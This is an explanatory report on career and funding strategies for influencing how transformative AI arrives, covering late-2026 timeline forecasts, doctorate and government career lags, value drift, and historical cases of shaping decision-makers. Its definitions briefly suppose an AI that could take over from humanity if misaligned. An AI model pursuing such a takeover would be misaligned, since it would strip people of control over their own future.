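# Strategies for influence over the decade before transformative AI

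## What are the slow and fast ways to influence how transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. It could speed up medical research and make most people richer, but it could also lead to catastrophe if people lose control of the systems or a small group uses them to seize power. A small community of researchers, officials, funders and campaigners is trying to make the good outcomes more likely. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Why AGI could be here soon* that a few thousand people work on the risks full time.

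People who want to influence how transformative AI arrives disagree about how long they have, and so about what to do. Some do work that has effects within months. Others train, teach, found institutions or start new fields of research, and expect the results in the 2030s.

### The basic terms

A forecast of advanced AI means little unless readers know which threshold it refers to. The most common is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has become harder to apply as the technology has come closer to it, and a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing models already qualify. In his essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to define the threshold by AI's effects on the world. He counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned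 (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These conditions could be met years apart, so his threshold is also imprecise. He chooses it because it matters most for planning, since he thinks events after that point will disrupt most plans that have not yet produced results.

An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. People often shorten it to a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the threshold. This hides how widely the probability is spread. For example, in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet,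 as Ord points out, he also gave a one-in-ten chance to a date more than 25 years off.

The *payoff lag* of a plan is the time between starting it and its main effects. Ord puts the lag for a book at about five years, because the author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, the publisher has to release it, and readers then need a year or more to act on it. A *slow strategy* is a plan with a payoff lag of about five to fifteen years.

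*Direct work*, such as doing safety research or drafting a law, acts on the problem itself. The alternative is to build capacity, for instance by acquiring *career capital*: the skills, connections, credentials, reputation and savings that raise a person's later impact. Direct work is often fast, though some of it, such as foundational research, may take ten years to produce results. Building capacity can also be fast, since a three-month fellowship can lead to a useful job the same year.

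*Leverage* is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular timeline is correct. It is separate from the timeline's probability. Someone might think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in 2028 and still prepare mainly for that case, because they believe one more person's work would help far more than if AI arrived in 2045.

### The main strategies

The lags below are orders of magnitude, and individual cases vary widely.

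| Strategy | What people do | Rough payoff lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | | |
| Building a career | Gain expertise and rise to a post with real authority in government, research or a company | 5 to 15 years |
| Cultivating future decision-makers | Teach, mentor and fund students who may later hold such posts | 10 to 15 years, less if they start out as advisers |
| Founding a field | Recruit, train and fund people in a new subject and create institutions for them | About 10 years |
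| Setting a research agenda | Write down the open problems and persuade researchers and funders to take them up | 5 to 10 years |
| **Fast** | | |
| Research on current systems | Test existing models for dangerous behaviour and develop safeguards for them | Months to 2 years |
| Work inside AI companies | Join a developer and influence its safety, security or policy decisions | Months to 2 years |
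| Urgent legislation | Draft and promote a law while politicians are paying attention | Months to 3 years |
| Public campaigns | Organise protests, petitions and media work to shift opinion or press companies | Weeks to 2 years |

A fast strategy may depend on an earlier slow one. Drafting a bill requires someone who knows how, and research on current models requires people with the right training. Newcomers may also need time before they can pursue any fast strategy. 80,000 Hours advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It says most people at the start of their careers will first need one to three years to learn a relevant skill.

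### Why the choice arises

Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 to become a safety researcher and finishes in late 2031. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think automated researchers are likely to replace human ones in 2027. If that happens, she graduates about four years after the events she was training for. If transformative AI comes in 2038, the median of Ord's forecast, she has six or seven years to use what she learned, and those years would have been worth more than a quick project in 2027.

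A plan that matures after the decisive years may be worth little, even if it is carried out well, while rushing to act may forgo a much larger effect later. Ord accepts that quick options beat most slow ones over a three-year horizon, but some slow projects compound. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and he estimates that their combined impact is thousands of times what he could have had alone. He picked this success himself, and such accounts leave out projects that failed, but it shows how large the effect of a slow project can be.

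The decisive years may also continue after AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities for another one to ten years, while AI research accelerates and companies first deploy the results. Someone who thinks AGI is three to five years away would then plan for four to fifteen years. 80,000 Hours therefore says that a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive or influential is probably worthwhile. Anyone who expects humans to lose control of events soon after AGI will think this period is too long.

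Some people hardly face this conflict. A job at a well-run organisation can offer both direct work and career capital, and 80,000 Hours recommends taking such a job where possible. The conflict mainly affects people who must give up one to get the other, such as a student deciding whether to leave university, a funder with one grant to make, or an official offered a job at an AI company.

### How the question has changed

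In 2014 Ord could still plan on having 25 to 35 years. In an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) describes how "long" timelines have since become short. She recalls that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within perhaps 10 or 20 years, while those with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. The burden of proof lay with the first group. For example, one 2016 post was an 8,500-word defense of the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

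At the time, it was the short-timelines side that recommended slow preparation. They argued that safety research and international consensus would take years or decades to build, so work should begin at once. A ten-year plan fitted inside the twenty-year forecasts that then counted as short, but it does not fit inside the forecasts people call short now. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of someone with a long timeline in 2026 is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

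One reader replied to Toner that this convergence holds mainly in technology circles. The reader reported that when someone asked a roomful of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes".

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now gives some of the earliest dates. It forecasts separate milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) in April and May 2026, and the panel's dates are among the latest. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can score such predictions, compares the panel's definition of AGI with those of other forecasters. According to the institute's *Experts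 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel's median date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

Ord and Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, fall between these. Ord cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast shrank from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The Metaculus figure in the table comes from the site's July 2026 list of questions on AGI. Company leaders have shortened their estimates too. Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two or three in October 2026. Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the matter seriously.

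| Forecaster | Made in | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
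| Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | April–May 2026 | Beats a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

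The forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. The first row describes something close to *full automation of AI R&D*, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that produces better AI. Several authors plan around that event instead of transformative AI because they expect it to set off the rest, but a person could accept 2027 for it and a later date for changes across the whole economy. Definitions don't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel. Cost aside, beating the top experts at virtually everything is a harder test than beating a top-tenth professional at most things, yet the AI Futures Project expects AI to pass the harder test decades before the panel expects it to pass the easier one. The project assumes no slowdown, which makes its dates somewhat earlier. Most of the remaining gap is plain disagreement,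 and the panel answered before the autumn's evidence came out.

That evidence led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts substantially within a few weeks. Its earlier revisions were modest. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030.

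On 5 November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it unusual access. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Even the most aggressive of the project's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. The project's simpler extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and its full model, fitted to METR's estimate, put it in February 2027. The project published these results within five days and warned of possible modelling errors.

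Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, and METR adds that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam is more skeptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, because it has not released comparable detail. He and METR could both be right about the different companies they examined.

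Recent track records somewhat favour the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to discount the panel's 2050, but a weaker reason to believe 2027, since a forecaster can be right about the next 18 months of capabilities and wrong about what it takes to transform an economy. Some predictions will be impossible to score. For example, the investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee notes, gave no definition.

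### Three broad views

People who work on the transition to transformative AI fall roughly into three camps. The first would *act now*, putting nearly all effort into work that produces results within a year or two. Lifland and colleagues, who are in this camp, call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development, followed by an international agreement. The second would *invest for the decade*, choosing work that takes much longer to produce results but brings greater influence later. The third would *hold a portfolio*, with different people and funders covering early and late arrival. Ord takes this position because he thinks the arrival date is deeply uncertain, though in an interview with Robert Wiblin he grants that work aimed at early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

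The boundaries are loose. Mowshowitz also wants more time before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks plans are bad if they assume the world will get past 2027 undisturbed, or if they depend entirely on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback if those events come later.

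## How long does it take to build a career that carries influence?

People can find an AI-related job within months, but they usually need years to reach a position with real authority. How many years depends on the route and on how much career capital the position requires.

### How career capital raises later impact

Each part of career capital helps in a different way. Skill makes a person's work better. A credential satisfies employers who require one. Connections bring news of openings, and 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* warns that the best organisations may not advertise theirs. Reputation affects whether a minister or a research director acts on someone's advice. Savings let a person take a badly paid or insecure job.

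Career capital is harder to exchange than money. A management consultant's contacts, for example, may do little to get her a job testing AI models. In a critical essay on the concept, Adekoya, Tan and B. argue that a given mix of skills and contacts helps people get some jobs and not others, so career capital is hard to measure in a single unit. They advise people to find out which jobs a particular step would open to them, and how likely they are to get one.

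Adekoya and colleagues also question how late people reach their most productive years. They quote an 80,000 Hours article saying that most people have little impact in their first couple of jobs, and that productivity in most fields seems to peak between 40 and 50. Someone who is 22 in 2026 will turn 40 in 2044, six years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Adekoya and colleagues reply that earnings, which are part of the evidence for a late peak, may rise with age because of hierarchy as much as ability. They add that physicists who won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2008 did the winning work at a mean age of 37. However, Nobel laureates are not typical, and even a peak at 37 would come too late for today's 22-year-old if Ord's median is right.

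### Research

People who earned research doctorates from American universities in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, 7.3 years from starting graduate school and 8.6 years from receiving a bachelor's degree. These figures come from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table based on a survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation. The time spent in the programme has barely changed since 2014.

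The length of a doctorate differs less between fields than students might expect. *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* gives a median of 5.7 years from entering the programme for computer and information sciences, based on 2,255 graduates, and 6.0 years for the social sciences. The gap is wider when measured from the bachelor's degree, at 8.3 years against 10.3, because social scientists more often do something else before the doctorate. 80,000 Hours says most American doctoral students take longer than seven years, which is true only if the time is counted from the start of graduate school. All these figures exclude the many students who never finish.

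A doctorate does not make someone an independent researcher. In biomedicine, the usual sign of independence is a first large grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), such as an R01, its standard project grant. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the median age at first award was 42 in the 2025 fiscal year, and 41 for the 1,204 recipients whose highest degree was a PhD. Someone who earns a bachelor's degree at 22 and takes the median time to finish a biology doctorate would be about 30, eleven years younger than the median PhD recipient of a first grant.

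The grant figures also leave out everyone who never won a grant, and the number of first-time winners fell by 30% between 2021 and 2025. NIH attributes part of the fall to paying for more projects in full at the outset. Its schemes for younger scientists are faster. The median ages in two of them are 34 and 37, but those two made only 53 first awards in 2025.

AI research has a shorter path to influence. A student with access to a model and some computing power can publish work that others use, without the laboratory and staff a biologist needs. Some researchers also skip the doctorate. 80,000 Hours describes how Bilal Chughtai left a doctorate in cosmology after one week, took a programming job, studied machine learning on the side and went through several fellowships. In less time than the doctorate would have taken, he joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability, the study of what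 happens inside AI models.

### Government

Junior staff can have real influence in a legislature. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95% of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form.

Congressional staff move up quickly. The Congressional Research Service used pay records from 2000 to 2016 to measure how long staff in US House members' offices had held their current posts. The median was 0.9 years for staff assistants, 0.8 for legislative correspondents, 1.2 for legislative assistants, 1.7 for legislative directors and 2.8 for chiefs of staff. Someone who spent the median time in each of the first four posts in turn could become a chief of staff after 4.6 years.

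Most careers probably take longer than these figures suggest. The figures count only the time people had served so far, and the Congressional Research Service warns that they may understate how long people spend in a post. Its data don't track whole careers, so they don't show what share of staff assistants ever become chiefs of staff. They are also ten years old.

High turnover creates vacancies for newcomers, but it also gives people less time to use a senior post once they have it. Only about 30% of chiefs of staff had been in the job for five years or more. Staffers can also lose their jobs abruptly when the member they work for retires or loses an election. Someone who wants to hold a senior post when transformative AI arrives could therefore reach it too early as well as too late.

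### AI companies and think tanks

The evidence on AI companies and think tanks is thinner and comes mostly from individual careers. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd describes how Jess Whittlestone moved from a philosophy degree at Oxford to a British government team that applied behavioural science, then to AI ethics and policy. She now heads AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Todd does not say how many years this took.

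He offers better evidence when he recalls that 80,000 Hours first urged readers to work on AI in 2015 or 2016. He says those who did are now often in senior posts at the main nonprofits, safety research teams and governments. This suggests that they took about ten years at most to reach those posts, and some may have taken much less. But he doesn't count the people who never reached one. The field was also tiny when this group joined, so they faced less competition than someone who starts now.

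People can enter the field much faster than they can become senior in it. Todd thinks they can move into policy, communications or operations jobs in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. People may also be promoted sooner at a growing company, because they don't have to wait for a senior colleague to retire.

| Horizon | Milestone | Approximate lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | First job in AI policy, communications or operations | A few months to 2 years | Advisers' estimates (80,000 Hours) |
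| Within 5 years | Legislative director in a House office | 3 years from entry | Sum of median times in post (Congressional Research Service) |
| About 5 years | Chief of staff in a House office | 5 years or more from entry | Sum of median times in post (Congressional Research Service) |
| 5 to 10 years | Doctorate in computer science | 5.7 years from entry, 8.3 from a bachelor's degree | Survey of graduates (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) |
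| About 10 years | Senior post in AI safety or policy | Up to 10 years | Todd's recollection (80,000 Hours) |
| More than 10 years | First large biomedical grant | About 19 years from a bachelor's degree | Median age of winners (NIH) |

### Should anyone still start a doctorate?

At the median pace, a doctorate begun in late 2026 ends in mid-2032, which is later than several forecasters expect AI to automate AI research. A doctorate may therefore seem too slow a route to influence.

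Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, disagreed in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). The Metaculus forecast he used had a median of July 2027, but it gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years away at the time. Excluding the forecast's 9% chance that AGI had already arrived, the chance of a six-year plan being in time was 41/91, or 45%. If any work after AGI is worthless, the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person more than about 2.2 times as effective (1/0.45).

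He did not want readers to rely on that number, arguing that such forecasts are unreliable and that people should spread their probabilities more widely than the Metaculus curve did. His main point was that the value of a doctorate varies enormously with the student, the supervisor and the group. Someone well suited to research may gain far more from a doctorate than they could lose from any plausible change in timelines, while many others should not do one even if AGI is a century away.

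Lawsen also denied that a doctorate delays a career by its full length. He compared it to an entry-level research job. Collin Burns, for example, was only in the second year of his doctorate when he produced a paper that Lawsen singled out. Lawsen noted that American students often spend the first year or two on classes. But people who go straight into work also spend their first couple of years learning the basics, so the difference between the two routes is smaller than six years.

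One reader accepted every point about personal fit but still thought the title was wrong. The reader argued that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should do doctorates and each applicant should have to clear a higher bar. Lawsen replied that he doubted the best allocation had changed that much, and that he distrusted attempts to decide centrally how many people should do what.

Another reader disputed the assumption that work is equally valuable in every year before AGI. The AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger came. Early recruits can recruit others, so a year of community-building now might achieve three to ten times as much as a year of it a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year would multiply the community by 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the tenfold estimate requires some years of faster growth.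 Technical research has a similar problem because some steps must wait for others, so a hundred people working for one year will achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. This reader agreed that moving the median estimate for AGI from 25 years away to 20 would hardly matter, but thought the probability of AGI within ten years should matter a great deal.

Lawsen acknowledged this effect but listed others that work against it. A doctorate replaces only the most junior years of a person's career. People who work shortly before AGI will have a better idea of what it will look like. Research leaders may also become more valuable as a field fills with beginners who need direction. He added that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than getting into one, although a student who waits until AGI arrives to leave will be too late.

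*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* stresses that a doctorate locks students in for three to seven years. It adds that universities can be poor places to learn, because projects run for months or years before students find out whether they worked, and students may see their supervisors only once a week, though it says a good mentor matters more than the type of institution. One researcher who had skipped a doctorate, mainly because industry paid better, told Lawsen that they now lacked academic contacts and credibility and had to work harder to learn rigorous methods. The researcher still found the freedom to learn only what the alignment problem required worthwhile.

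Lawsen's calculation depends on a forecast from early 2023, and most of the forecasts that concern this community have become more urgent since. His argument about fit still holds for someone who can do useful safety research from the first or second year, because most of the benefit comes before she finishes the degree. It is much weaker for a student who would spend five years on an unrelated subject to earn a credential. He also noted that if today's methods lead directly to AGI, the most relevant research uses the largest models, which companies can access more easily than universities can. A one- or two-year master's degree involves the same choice on a smaller scale.

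### What 80,000 Hours now advises

80,000 Hours used to put more emphasis on flexible career capital, the kind people gain from a few years at a large consultancy. Its current guide says such jobs are still valuable, but that other routes into high-impact work are often faster. It favours small, growing organisations with a strong record, policy fellowships, and posts with politicians or think tanks. For people who cannot get these, it suggests spending 3 to 12 months learning a skill that employers value and can verify. It recommends doctorates only in carefully chosen subjects, partly because the odds of getting a research job vary so much (about 70% for statistics graduates and 40% for psychology graduates). The guide calls working at a leading AI company a difficult question, because employees learn a great deal but may also help to speed up the risks.

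Todd asks people to consider three scenarios for AI timelines. In the first, the AI companies are right, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2030 or even 2028. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

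Todd then describes two opposing ways to respond. One is to act as if the shortest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. If AGI turns out to be further away, there will be time to change plans. The other is to start from what a person can do. By 2029, a student who has just begun university may not have graduated, whereas someone who has spent ten years working up through government might have "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more" ability to help. As a compromise, he suggests that people plan for a scenario a little longer than the shortest. He says younger people should lean towards the middle scenario, while those who are already well established can concentrate on the shortest because they have less to gain from further preparation.

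Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where two curves cross, one for a person's rising ability and one for the falling leverage of work on AI. Weighing the two is sound, but the crossing point is not quite the right year. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. A graduate who doubles her ability in two years should wait even if leverage is falling steeply, while an official who improves by 3% a year should not.

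The size of the gain matters most here, and Todd's evidence for it is weak. In an online comment, Todd wrote that investing in career capital, organisations or movements gives about ten times the leverage, enough to outweigh a chance of being too late. He doesn't explain how he reached that figure or the one in the interview. The interview also compares a new graduate with an official who reached an influential position, and many who try will not. If one in five succeeds and becomes ten times as effective, and the others gain nothing, the average gain is 2.8 times. The comparison also overstates the advantage of the slow plan, because a graduate who spends ten years on direct work would build skills and contacts too. A large gain is plausible for a few people, but a typical applicant should expect much less than a tenfold gain.

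Todd thinks forecasts shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans, though he does not want anyone to revise them every month. He thinks many should still choose paths that increase their influence into the 2030s.

### Can a newcomer become an expert in a year?

Some people who advise on AI policy careers think newcomers can rise far faster than these lags imply. They say they have seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow question within about twelve months. They offer a reasonable explanation, which is that many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a determined reader can read nearly everything written on some of them in a few months.

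The evidence is mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours describes Elena, who was working on pandemic prevention at the White House at 21, a case it calls extreme. While taking a technical degree, and with little policy experience, she began contacting everyone she could find in the field. She then spent a summer in Washington and met every contact for coffee until one meeting led to an internship. 80,000 Hours also describes Jeffrey Ding, who noticed that English speakers knew little about AI in China and began translating Chinese articles for a newsletter that reached 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor and has testified to the US Senate, but 80,000 Hours gives no dates for these steps.

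Advisers are likely to remember and talk about people who became experts within a year, while people who gave up after six months rarely stay in touch. Suppose 500 people try to become experts in a year and 15 manage it. An adviser who knows all 15 has many examples, but the success rate is 3%. The same bias affects the advice to study how fast risers worked, since many of those who failed may also have gone to conferences and written newsletters. A fairer test would take everyone who entered a fellowship in a given year and ask people who had no part in training them how many had become leading experts twelve months later.

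Someone can realistically aim to become an expert on a new question within a year, in the sense of being one of the few people who understand it. Getting a minister or a company to act on that understanding is harder, and depends partly on luck and on whether the question becomes urgent. The stories are good evidence that the fast route exists, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it works.

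### Will people still want the same thing?

A plan to gain influence first and use it later also fails if the person loses interest in the original aim, a change known as *value drift*. Adekoya and colleagues describe how someone can take a job for the skills and contacts, make friends there and get used to the salary. The right time to leave is hard to judge and leaving is always risky, so the person may leave late or never. One reader of their essay imagined a person on a six-figure salary in technology who decides to keep the job and donate instead of making the planned switch.

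Value drift could affect many people. Adekoya and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, in which about twice as many members prioritized career capital as prioritized immediate impact. They call value drift a significant and underexplored danger. They mention earlier estimates but give no figures, so we can't derive a yearly rate from their essay.

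Small differences in that rate would matter a lot over a decade. The rates in the first column below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Share who abandon the aim each year | Still pursuing it after 5 years | Still pursuing it after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

If 10% of people drifted away each year and contributed nothing afterward, even a tenfold gain in effectiveness would shrink to an average of about 3.5 times after a decade. That assumption is too harsh for some of them, who may still give money or come back later. Nor is everyone who leaves a loss, because some will have found a better cause or learned that the original plan was mistaken. To measure the true rate, researchers would have to follow everyone who made such a plan, including those who stop answering surveys, since they are the most likely to have drifted.

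Adekoya and colleagues suggest that people who take an outside job to build career capital should keep up their old friendships, go to the community's events and do side projects related to their aim. People whose first job already deals with AI risk don't need to switch back.

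## Does cultivating future decision-makers work?

Someone can try to influence the people who hold senior posts, or who may hold them later, instead of spending ten years rising to one. They can teach people already in office, train people and place them in junior posts, or back candidates at the start of their political careers.

Teaching office-holders has the shortest causal chain. An official learns a new way to think about a problem and decides the next case differently, so the effects can begin within months. Junior staff can draft and advise almost at once, but they usually need ten years or more to gain authority of their own. Donating to a candidate involves a longer chain, because the candidate has to win, keep caring about the issue and gain enough standing to pass a law. A state legislator might do all this in three years, while a future committee chair in Congress may need decades.

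### A two-week course for judges

The best quantitative evidence concerns teaching people who already hold power. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies an economics course for US federal judges. Henry Manne, a prominent figure in law and economics (the economic analysis of legal rules), started the course in 1976, and it ran once or twice a year until 1998. Corporations and business-friendly foundations provided much of the money. Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel, at the organisers' expense, and attended demanding lectures by economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken the course, including many Democratic appointees.

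Judges who attended differed from those who never did, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Ash and colleagues instead compared attenders with other attenders. Suppose two judges on the same court took the course, one in 1980 and the other in 1985. If the first began to vote against regulators more often after 1980 and the second did not change until later, the course is a plausible cause. Their model treats each decision as a sum:

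decision = judge's usual tendency + conditions in that court that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + other factors

The effect of the course is γ. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges should have received the same kinds of cases as their colleagues. Luck also affected when judges attended, because the organisers filled places in order of application and, until the late 1980s, often moved late applicants to a later session.

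Ash and colleagues applied this method to about 200,000 decisions by appeal courts and a million criminal sentences.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades over time |
| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may have begun to shift before the course |
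| Conservative votes in economic appeals | Up 5 to 30 points, depending on the model | Small sample |
| Conservative votes in other appeals | Up 2 to 6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero | Small sample |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | Up 6 points | An earlier trend may explain part of it |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% | Sensitive to the choice of model |

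The pattern across cases suggests that the judges absorbed what they were taught. They voted more conservatively in economic cases but not measurably so in others. Their sentences became harsher for most crimes, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant for offences involving drugs, which Friedman wanted to legalise.

The estimates are less certain than they appear from the headline numbers. In several versions of the analysis, judges had begun to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they attended the course. This trend disappears under some reasonable changes to the model, but Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that judges who were already becoming more conservative chose to attend. The results for language and for votes against agencies disappear when busier courts and years are given more weight.

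The design is also limited to short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group later take the course, and it can't show how judges who never attended would have responded. When Ash and colleagues add those judges to the comparison, the effects on agency votes and prison sentences remain, but the effect on language is no longer significant, probably because the added judges were picking up economic ideas elsewhere. The course may therefore have taught some judges ideas that they would have met a few years later anyway.

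It is fairly clear that the course changed some decisions, but no figure for its share of the national trend is reliable. Ash and colleagues multiply their lowest estimate of the course's effect on conservative voting in economic cases, 5 percentage points, by the 40% of judges who attended. That gives 2 points, or a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. With their 30-point estimate, the same calculation would give 60%. Boing Boing's *A data-driven look at the devastating efficacy of a far-right judge-education program* quotes an earlier draft's estimate of 28–42%. The claim that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement also appears in the abstract of the 2022 working paper by Ash and colleagues, but not in the abstract of the version published in 2026.

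### Would a course on AI have the same effect?

A course is one of the few ways to influence decision-makers that could work even if transformative AI is only two years away. Judges' votes changed soon after they attended Manne's course, although he needed 14 years to reach 40% of federal judges.

Federal judges were unusually well suited to this strategy because they hold office for life, have wide discretion and decide many cases, and later courts must follow many of their rulings. Between 1976 and 2005, judges who had taken the course wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals. A minister, by contrast, may lose her post within two years and needs her party's support. There is some evidence that elected officials respond to information too. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment by Hjort and colleagues in Brazil, in which mayors who learned the results of policy research changed their beliefs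 and policies.

The content of a course also matters. Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded judges because it was a rigorous general method taught by academics with reputations to protect, and that judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. Specialists in AI risk agree much less about their subject than economists do about supply and demand. The course also changed judges' language most in the early years, when the ideas were new to them. Officials in 2026 hear about AI constantly, so another general introduction will probably have less effect than it would have had in 2020. A course on something few of them understand, such as how to check a company's safety claims, might do better.

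### Students who came to power decades later

Teaching people before they hold power takes longer. *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao, 2020) examined decisions by federal trial judges from 1932 to 2016. Judges who had attended law schools with many teachers of law and economics used more economic reasoning in their decisions. However, students who already liked economics may have chosen those schools.

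Chile is the most famous historical case. In 1956 the University of Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile began an exchange, paid for by the US government, that sent Chilean students to Chicago to study economics. Many came home to teach, and for years they had little influence on national policy. In 1970 some of them helped write an economic programme for the conservative presidential candidate Jorge Alessandri. After he lost to the socialist Salvador Allende, they drafted a longer plan, which became known as *El Ladrillo* ("the brick").

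The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. The Chicago-trained economists did not gain control of policy until 1975, when Sergio de Castro, one of the first exchange students, became economy minister. They cut public spending sharply, sold state companies and opened the country to imports. The governments elected after 1990 kept much of this system.

It therefore took 19 years for the exchange to shape national policy, and it did so under a dictatorship that killed and tortured its opponents. The economists had a plan ready when a policy window opened, but nobody who designed the exchange in 1956 could have predicted the coup. Without the coup, most of the economists might have remained professors. The Chilean exchange is also famous because it had such a large effect. Many other exchange programmes trained foreign students without changing a country's economy, so a funder should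 not treat this outcome as typical.

The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers founded by law students in 1982, had a more predictable route to power. Steven Teles describes its growth in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). In the 1970s, conservative donors had funded law firms to fight cases for their side, but most of the firms achieved little, partly because they were too close to local businesses and had few links to the profession's elite. The society instead held debates, introduced students to professors and judges, and avoided official positions on cases or legislation, which let members who disagreed stay in the organisation. Teles also stresses that its donors gave for years without demanding measurable results.

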